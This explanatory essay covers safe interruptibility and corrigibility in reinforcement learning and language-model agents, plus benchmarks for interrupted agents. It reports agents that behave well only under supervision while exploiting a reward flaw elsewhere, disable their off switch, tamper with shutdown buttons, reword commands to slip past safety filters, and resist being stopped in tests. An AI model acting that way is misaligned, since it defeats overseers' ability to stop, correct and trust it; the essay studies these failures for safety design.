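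### Two routes to a customer

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a long route for a reward of 6. The short route crosses a loading yard, where the operator takes over on half of the trips and turns the robot back, and the reward for those trips is 0. Nobody interrupts the robot on the long route.

Many reinforcement learning methods keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the old estimate a little towards a new one:

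$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{next}}\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, which is 1 in this example. The methods differ in $Q_{\text{next}}$, the value they give to the state the robot has just reached. In the yard, driving on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0.

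*Sarsa* updates its values using the action that the robot actually carried out next. The robot drives on in half of the trips and turns back in the other half, so the short route's value settles around 5 and the robot takes the long route, which earns 6. If the operator later stops intervening, the robot keeps earning 6 instead of 10 until it has tried the short route often enough to relearn its value.

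*Q-learning* values the short route by the best action available in the yard, even if the robot did something else there. The best action is to drive on, so the short route keeps its value of 10, and the robot keeps choosing it no matter how often the operator turns it back.

Orseau and Armstrong's modified method, *Safe Sarsa*, uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. If the robot explores by picking one of the two actions at random 10% of the time, its own policy would turn it back on 5% of its visits to the yard. The short route is then worth 9.5, and its value rises to 10 as exploration decreases.

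The same arithmetic can lead the robot to favour actions that get it interrupted. Suppose the reward for the short route is 4 when the robot drives it alone, because it gets stuck, and 10 when the operator guides it through, which she does half the time. Sarsa averages the two to value the route at 7, so the robot prefers it to the long one and comes to depend on being rescued. Q-learning values the operator's manoeuvre at 10, so the robot learns to make it without her, provided it is one of the robot's own possible actions.

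This depends on which action the software records. If it records "drive on" when the operator has turned the robot back, Q-learning also estimates that driving on has an average value of 5, and the robot takes the long route.

### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, not as an event in the world. If $h$ is the history so far, the agent acts according to

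$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The agent ordinarily follows the policy $\pi$, and during an interruption it follows $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, which might be to stand still. $I(h)$, a number from 0 to 1, determines whether an interruption should start, for instance because the operator has pressed a button. The cap $\theta_t$ is the probability that the button works when pressed.

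A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every $I$ and every $\pi_{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence of caps rising to 1 for which

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \rightarrow 0.$$

$V^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the reward the policy would earn from time $t$ onwards if nobody interrupted it again, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ is the most that any policy could earn. The history $h_t$ includes all past interruptions, so they may change what the agent has experienced, but the agent must eventually act as well as if it had never been interrupted and never would be again. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap between $V^{*}(h_t)$ and $V^{\pi}(h_t)$, averaged over time, go to zero.

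Q-learning meets the strong version under these conditions:

- There is a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink, but not too quickly.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, even with the interruptions.
- Its random exploration fades, so that it eventually chooses the action with the highest value.

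Safe Sarsa meets the definition under the same conditions, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong show this with a two-state task and a discount of 0.5. One strategy gets a reward of 1 at every step, for a total value of 2 without interruptions, but it passes through a state where an interruption can force an action that gives no reward. If such interruptions happen at least half the time, the strategy's value falls below 1.75. The alternative avoids that state and gets 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns the alternative, which remains 0.2 below the first strategy's value without interruptions.

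### How other algorithms respond to overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalised this to any situation in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. The model adds a rule $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. The rule can represent an operator's override, a safety filter or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

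They compared four algorithms. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, learn the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary version of Sarsa, allows for overrides at later steps but not at the present one. An *evolution strategy* tries many variations of a policy and keeps whatever raises the total reward, so it adapts to overrides in any way that increases that reward.

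One experiment gave the agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task paid 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward paid 1 more in either place. When the agent was about to act in reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt, at a cost of 3. The agent got the setting it had chosen 90% of the time. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result, and the average rewards follow from the payoffs:

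| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

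A policy that behaved well everywhere would have averaged 1.8. The evolution strategy scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are probably preferable despite their very poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

In another test, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. A supervisor might permanently stop it on the way unless it first went to a button that disabled the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

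A third test showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. A bottle of whisky lay on the agent's path, and drinking it gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with the other two algorithms avoided it. An algorithm that ignores an operator's overrides also ignores damage to the agent if both take the form of modified actions.

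A designer can sometimes make an agent treat drunken stumbling differently from an operator's overrides by choosing which action to log. If the software records the action that the drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For the operator's overrides, the software should record the executed action, so that the overrides don't count against the agent's choice. This works only if the modification depends only on the current state and the policy's choice there, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

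### Learning by trying everything

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which no real agent can do. Some actions are too dangerous to try even once. The requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes actions with a commit point, since an agent that has bought a non-refundable ticket can't return to the state in which it still had the money.

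The cap on interruptions is part of the same problem. If the operator always turned the robot back in the yard, it would never learn the value of driving on, so the button has to fail now and then. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is sufficient for the button to work with probability $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the button works 90% of the time after about 22,000 steps, but reaches 99% only after about $10^{43}$. Another schedule is $1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a given state. With $c = 1$, it reaches 99% after 10,000 visits. Neither schedule would be acceptable if the operator were turning the robot back because a forklift was in the way. In the route example, the cap can be 1 from the start because the operator intervenes on only half of the trips and the robot gets enough practice on the others.

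Developers can avoid much of this by training in a simulation, where a failed stop harms nobody, and then freezing the policy before anyone uses it. Interruptions can't change the values of a policy that has stopped learning. Orseau and Armstrong make the same point and say the real difficulty is with agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. Langlois and Everitt's results also show that tiny problems don't need infinite training, although ten million steps is a lot for a task with three states.

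Safe interruptibility also assumes the reward is right. If the yard is dangerous and the reward doesn't reflect this, a robot trained with Q-learning will head through it every day, and the operator will have to turn it back.

### Agents that can predict their overseers

Q-learning ignores the operator because of its update rule, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that predicts what people will do and plans around it. Even if it were never interrupted in training, such an agent could work out that the short route is worth 5.

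In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make it less likely that somebody presses it, or press it itself. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to follow one. For example, suppose the agent expects a payoff of 10 if nobody stops it and 0 if somebody does, and the chance of being stopped is 50%. Leaving the button alone is worth 5, but tampering that reduces the chance to 10% is worth 9.

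One of those assumptions is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He also argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, which can outweigh its reasons to keep running. The theorem therefore shows what to expect from an agent whose training gave it no such goal, but does not show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

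Orseau and Armstrong offer a partial answer. They make two small changes to an idealised planner that considers every computable deterministic world, and prove that the modified planner is safely interruptible in the weaker, average sense. Planning by itself therefore doesn't rule out safe interruptibility. But this planner chooses its actions as if nobody would interrupt it again, and no computer could run it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about people switching machines off, and nothing prevents it from using that information when it plans.

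### Indifference and help

An agent that is perfectly indifferent to being interrupted would still be a mediocre partner in a handover. MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) presented Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to *corrigibility*, which is a broader aim than indifference. As Thorstad recounts, Soares and colleagues (2015) asked that a corrigible agent tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not manipulate or deceive its programmers. They also asked that it tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

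The delivery robot trained by Q-learning wouldn't try to break the operator's radio link. But it wouldn't report a broken link either, and it might drive through a tunnel that blocks the signal if doing so saved a minute. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to leave irreversible steps until last, stay close to a safe point or write a handover note.

Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as a shutdown at two every morning. The agent should then prepare its tasks so that the stop does little harm, and they suggest this may need a completely different solution. One possibility is to reward the preparation directly, by having a grader check the task at random moments and give credit for an up-to-date note and a consistent world state. Because the agent would earn this credit whether or not anybody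 interrupts, it would have a reason to be ready for an interruption but no reason to avoid or cause one.

An agent should also have some influence over when it is interrupted. Thornley's version of the problem requires that an agent never try to cause a shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe ought to encourage its own shutdown. Likewise, a booking agent stuck on a payment page should ask its user to take over, but it shouldn't get stuck on purpose to raise its score with the user's help.

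### Language-model agents

Developers train language-model agents largely with on-policy methods, in which the model learns from its own current attempts. The model tries a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely.

Whether overrides affect what an agent learns depends on whether the value of an action includes the effect of later overrides, not on whether training is on-policy. Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning isn't, and researchers who had run earlier versions of the off-switch and whisky tests suspected that on-policy training was the problem. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

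In language-model training it often will, because one score commonly covers a whole attempt. Many of the methods descend from REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the score that followed. Applied to the route example, its average push towards the short route is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar R_{\text{short}} - \bar R_{\text{long}}\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the present probability of choosing that route and each $\bar R$ is a route's average score. With $p = 0.5$ and no interruptions, the push is $0.25 \times (10 - 6) = 1$. With the operator's overrides it is $0.25 \times (5 - 6) = -0.25$, so training steers the model towards the long route, as Sarsa does.

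Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE only on a small artificial problem, in which the software favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE learned a different policy from all the other algorithms and had the lowest average reward. Langlois and Everitt left a full account of its behaviour to future work. Orseau and Armstrong had also left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. There is therefore no theorem to rely on for language-model agents.

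People may rarely interrupt an agent during training, but a time limit or a blocked command can have the same effect. If a coding agent loses its whole score whenever a safety filter blocks a command, it may learn to choose better commands, or to reword the same command so that the filter misses it. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

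Leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data would restore the short route's average to 10, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a new bias. If the operator steps in only when the robot is about to hit a forklift, deleting those trips removes all the evidence that the robot drives badly near forklifts.

Another remedy, proposed by Armstrong in 2015, is to compensate the agent for the interruption. The training software estimates what the attempt would have scored without the override and gives the agent that amount. If the credit is $c$, the short route is worth $(10 + c)/2$, which beats the long route as long as $c$ is more than 2. The estimate can therefore be quite poor and still prevent the detour. If $c$ is more than 10, however, an override scores higher than an uninterrupted trip, and the robot has a reason to provoke one. An estimate that is slightly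 too low is thus safer than one that is too high.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write down how a model should respond to a stop. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways that people can understand (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). A model would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters. Anthropic had published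 a constitution for its Claude models years earlier.

In the published tests that Thorstad reviewed in June 2026, some leading models resisted being stopped, but clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended the resistance.

A written rule can reach a language model as an instruction, which is impossible with a table of values. But Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait when the software compacted its transcript, so a rule about stopping should also shape the training. How much it helps there depends on how the grader applies it. Suppose the delivery robot can also take the short route and block the operator's signal:

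| Behaviour | Score for deliveries only | Violations score 0 | Violations score 0, accepted stops earn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, accepting overrides | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Short route, blocking the signal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Counting violations as failures removes the reward for open resistance, but the robot still does best by taking the long route, which breaks no rule. Only the scoring in the last column makes it worth taking the short route and accepting the operator's decisions.

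That scoring also depends less on catching every violation. If the grader detects a fraction $q$ of the blocked signals, blocking scores $10(1-q)$ on average. Without credit for accepted stops, the grader has to catch more than 40% of them before the long route scores higher than blocking. With a credit of 10, accepting the override scores higher than blocking as soon as the grader catches any. With a more cautious credit of 8, the grader has to catch just over 10%.

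## Testing a handover and what tests have found

If a booking agent completes 60% of its tasks after a takeover, the handover may be badly designed, or the agent may complete only 60% even when nobody interrupts it. To find out which, a tester has to run the same tasks with and without a takeover.

### Matched runs

A test of a handover design can go as follows:

1. Run each task several times without a handover. Record the results and the number of actions, and note how much both vary by chance.
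2. Start again from the same state and have the operator take over partway through, for example after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual number of actions. Add takeovers just before and just after each commit point, because fixed percentages will rarely land there.
3. In some runs, have the operator hand back without changing anything. In others, have her make a scripted change, such as moving the flight to Friday.
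4. Compare each run with the uninterrupted runs of the same task. If the operator's change altered the goal, the uninterrupted runs should have the new goal from the start.
5. Change one part of the design, such as the note the agent receives at the handback, and repeat.

The runs in which the operator changes nothing are especially useful. Any loss in them beyond chance comes only from the change of controller.

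*ContinuityBench* turns existing agent benchmarks into tests of this kind. It runs a task without interruption as a baseline, and also interrupts the task at controlled points and resumes it from the state it was in. It also varies how much the resuming agent learns about the earlier work, as *Handoff Debt* did.

Suppose a tester runs 200 booking tasks once without a handover and once with a handover in which the operator changes nothing. With the handover, 20 tasks that had succeeded fail, and 8 that had failed succeed. The net loss is 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 11 points. A handover that changes nothing has no obvious way to fix a task, so the 8 new successes are probably due to chance, and about 8 of the 20 new failures may be too.

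### What to measure

Final success is the easiest result to record, but it can hide a bad handover. A traveller may end up with the right hotel room and pay for it twice. These measures cover more of what can go wrong:

| Measure | Heated tank | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the jump | Change in the valve opening at the switch | Actions after the handback that still follow the old plan |
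| Time to settle | Seconds until the temperature matches the uninterrupted run | Actions until the agent is making progress again |
| Final success | The tank reaches its setpoint | The bookings match the traveller's final request |
| Repeated or late effects | Valve movements after the operator has taken over | Second payments, and payments that go through after the software has confirmed a stop |
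| Discarded work | Heat lost during the switch | Correct steps that the agent undoes or does again |
| Operator's report | Whether she knows if the valve is on manual or automatic | Whether she knows if she, the agent or nobody can act |

The tester should count repeated and late effects where they happen, for example in the hotel's payment records, as Khan's tests of stop functions did. The agent's own transcript may leave them out. Similarly, a voice agent can fall silent while an order it has already placed goes ahead. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, found that many tests check whether an agent stops talking when interrupted, but few check the state of the task afterwards. *IHBench* (2026), an exception, tests whether a voice agent returns to the right place in a fixed procedure.

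*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) scored agents in more detail. In its 200 tasks, a main agent keeps working while other agents do parts of the job and report back. For each task, the benchmark lists what the main agent must change after a particular report, what it must leave alone, what it must not do and what it must check again. These points make up half the score, and the final state makes up the other half. A later repair can improve the final-state score but doesn't win back points lost for a forbidden action.

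Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100. They did worst on repeated reports, averaging 8.6, although the right response to a repeated report is mostly to leave finished work alone. An agent that ends its run before the report arrives scores zero, so some low scores may reflect stopping early. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

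To measure whether the operator knows who has control, the tester can freeze the screen shortly after a handover, ask her who can act now, and compare her answer with the software's record. The tester should also ask at moments when no handover has happened. Otherwise, an operator who always answers "I can" would look well informed after every takeover.

### How many trials

Suppose a handover design must fail less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $p = 0.01$:

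$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

So the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and the tester has to choose between the two in advance. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1%, which might be more suitable for payments, takes about 3,000 clean trials. After 20 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 14%.

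The trials also have to cover the conditions that matter. Testers who run three hundred takeovers at the same point in the same booking learn very little about a takeover during payment.

A test that finds no difference in success rate may have been too small to detect one. To show that a handover does no harm, the tester has to decide how large a loss would be acceptable and then show that the real loss is smaller. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, uses this method to compare two agent frameworks. Its main study has 2,880 paired trials and treats the frameworks as equivalent if they differ by less than 10 percentage points, which would be much too wide a margin for a handover in the middle of a payment.

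### Changing a request partway through

Zou and colleagues published InterruptBench, their test of interrupted web agents, in April 2026. Its 165 tasks take place on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, a shop and the shop's management system. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a message correcting it. The researchers checked that the agent needed the message to get the right answer.

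The agent first carries out the flawed request to the end. The software then replays the first 60% of its actions, adds the message, and lets the agent continue. The main result is a success curve,

$$\mathrm{SR}(k) = \frac{\text{tasks completed within } k \text{ actions of the message}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33% to 38%. The other three models, from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, completed between 22% and 30% within 30 actions. Since completion rates rose little after 10 actions, an agent that hasn't finished by then will probably need more help.

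The paired results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much it depended on the message:

| Message | Succeeded without it | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it but failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 | 1 |
| Revision | 4 of 165 | 89 of 165 | 1 |
| Retraction | 50 of 165 | 85 of 165 | 6 |

(The captions in the paper's appendix swap two of the labels. These counts follow the labels in the main text, which fit the success curves.)

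Zou and colleagues call broken tasks rare in the addition test, where each model had one to five. But a message can break only a task that would have succeeded without it. Across all six models and three kinds of message, there were 335 such cases, and 70 (21%) failed after the message. Some of those 70 might have failed on a second attempt even without the message, and repeated runs without it would have shown how many.

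In one failed map task, the user asked the agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then changed the starting point to Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The old starting point stayed in the form, and the agent reported times for the old route. A tester who checked only whether the agent had acknowledged the user's message could have missed the error.

Additions hardly changed the average number of actions, but they increased output by 8% for Opus, 22% for Sonnet and 44% for Haiku. Additions rarely caused a task to fail, but in the four tasks where this happened to Sonnet, it took an average of 22 more actions and wrote about 8,600 more tokens than without the message. For revisions and retractions, Opus wrote about 28% less with the message than without it, probably because it stopped searching for something that matched the flawed request.

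Since the runs without the message never had the correct request, none of these figures gives the cost of the interruption itself.

In another experiment, the first request had several faults, and up to three messages corrected them. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 21% with two messages and didn't improve with the third. The increases mostly reflect the information in the messages, since the agent couldn't know the full request until the last one arrived. With all three messages, Opus did worse than the 55% it achieved after a single addition. This suggests several corrections are harder to incorporate than one, although the first requests also had more faults.

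The timing results are less reliable. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came after 20% of the first run, and in 57% when it came after 80%. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models do better with late messages while smaller ones do worse. However, their table lists identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek on each website at three of the four message positions, which is almost certainly a mistake.

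*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer changes goals during the conversation, and the test counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%.

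"Recovered" means only that the agent acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the customer to a human. On the same tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered less often than GPT-4o (79.2% of the time) but had a better overall task score (69.9% compared with 59.5%). The definition also treats every transfer to a human as a failure, so it is a poor measure for an agent that should hand over when it can't help. The test's count of duplicate tool calls is more useful. On new retail tasks, the test classed 89% of GPT-4o's calls as redundant, mostly because the model kept repeating the same lookups.

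### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they act or answer, and a user may interrupt before they finish. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this with maths and programming problems. They stopped models at points between 10% and 90% of the way through their usual reasoning, inserted a message and let them continue. Each kind of message produced a characteristic failure:

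| Message | Failure | What the model does | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer now | Reasoning leakage | Continues its reasoning inside the answer | Answers up to ten times as long |
| Answer faster | Panic | Ends its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer | Accuracy falls by up to 30% |
| The problem has changed | Self-doubt | Questions the change and goes on with the old problem | Accuracy falls by up to 60% |

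When a model was stopped immediately, its answer was usually more accurate the longer it had been reasoning. But a user who wanted an answer at once might not get one, because on programming problems some models continued their reasoning in code comments even after the software had forced them to start writing the answer.

The researchers counted a run as panic if the model ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining space. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of runs when the request to hurry came 30% of the way through, and in 4.6% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often.

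Late changes to the problem hurt performance the most. About 80% of the errors in this condition involved self-doubt, according to a classifier that agreed with human judgments 88% of the time. In one example, the user corrected a range of scores from 0–y to 1–y, and the model went back and forth between the two versions.

One fix was to add a sentence to the model's reasoning, in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of maths problems but helped less on AIME and programming. The sentence is risky for an agent that reads web pages, though, because the model hasn't verified anything and an attacker could write the same words. The agent's software should establish where a message came from and mark it in a way that a web page can't imitate.

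Wu and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, because their method requires inserting text into a model's reasoning, which providers of closed models don't allow. They roughly imitated the method with GPT-5.4-Mini by having it write its reasoning as part of its answer. All three failures occurred, but this didn't test how the model normally reasons. The models had no tools, so their failures couldn't leave half-finished work behind.

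### Newer models and shared files

Stronger models have since replaced those tested in InterruptBench. Two later studies tested newer models on programming tasks, and both found that interruptions still cause failures.

In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user edit the code while an agent was repairing it. Users had changed the project's files in 59% of the real coding sessions that the researchers analysed. For the test, a separate AI agent wrote small, plausible edits that would make the repair fail. When the agent being tested reached the relevant code, the software tried to apply an edit and sent a message explaining it, up to three times per task.

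Across nine models and 200 tasks, the average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B's fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. On 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, the rates of the two strongest models fell by 10 and 8 points, but each task was run twice, so those drops represent only five and four runs out of 50.

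Tan and colleagues also ran controls. Harmless edits changed the average by only 0.1 points. Messages without an edit had small effects in both directions, and edits without a message lowered the success rate of all four models tested. Explaining an edit didn't reliably help. In 63.3% of the failures the researchers examined, the agent had left the user's conflicting code in place.

But the simulated user was always wrong, so an agent that undid every user edit would do very well on this test and be infuriating to work with. A test of handbacks must also include edits the agent should keep, such as a renamed function or a flight moved to Friday, and measure how often the agent reverses them.

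*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how much an interruption alone harms an agent's work. The agent either works on one programming task without interruption or alternates between it and four other unfinished tasks in the same conversation. Each task has its own copy of the files, so work on the other tasks can't damage the main one. The main task's instructions are the same in both versions, and only that task counts toward the score.

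Across 200 tasks, switching lowered the success rate of all seven agents, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5% to 38.0%. The agents sometimes confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had already done. Returning to the main task also took more tokens, with the later stages alone using 1.4 to 3 times as many as the whole uninterrupted run.

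The average loss may differ in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the tasks partly on the results of earlier runs. Each session allowed at most three extensions after a timeout, however many tasks it contained. Longer sessions were more likely to use up all three, which could explain some of the failures.

Much of the loss was avoidable. Chang and colleagues built an add-on that shows the model only the history relevant to the current task, with a short record of the task's requirements, progress and remaining work. The add-on raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's completion rate on interrupted tasks from 31.5% to 47.0%, about the same as its rate without interruptions, and GLM-5.3's from 43.0% to 48.5%. The same kind of record would suit a handback.

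*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) applies a similar idea to navigation. An agent has to interrupt its first task to carry out a second, then resume the first from wherever the second left the agent.

### The missing operator

InterruptBench, AgentChangeBench and the study of reasoning models change what the agent is told, as StreamBench did. In a real takeover, the operator also changes the environment the agent works in, and she may not mention everything she did. SWE-Touch includes such changes, but a program makes them, and they are deliberately wrong.

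None of these tests measures the operator. An agent could get a perfect score in all of them while its user wrongly believed it had stopped, or didn't know it had already paid for a hotel. Driving researchers do measure the driver, using takeover times and steering after the switch, but their methods need some adapting for an agent that can wait.

In a full test, real users would take over, change something and hand control back. Testers would ask them who was in control and what the agent had done, and would record any actions the agent repeated and the final result. Running 299 such trials with people is expensive. Having 30 people do ten each wouldn't provide 300 independent trials, because a person who misunderstands the display once may misunderstand it every time. People also improve with practice, as drivers did by their second takeover.

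It therefore makes sense to test with both scripted operators and people. A scripted operator can take over thousands of times to look for rare software faults, such as a payment that goes through after a stop. A smaller study with people can look for common misunderstandings. Sarter and Woods found several with just twenty pilots.
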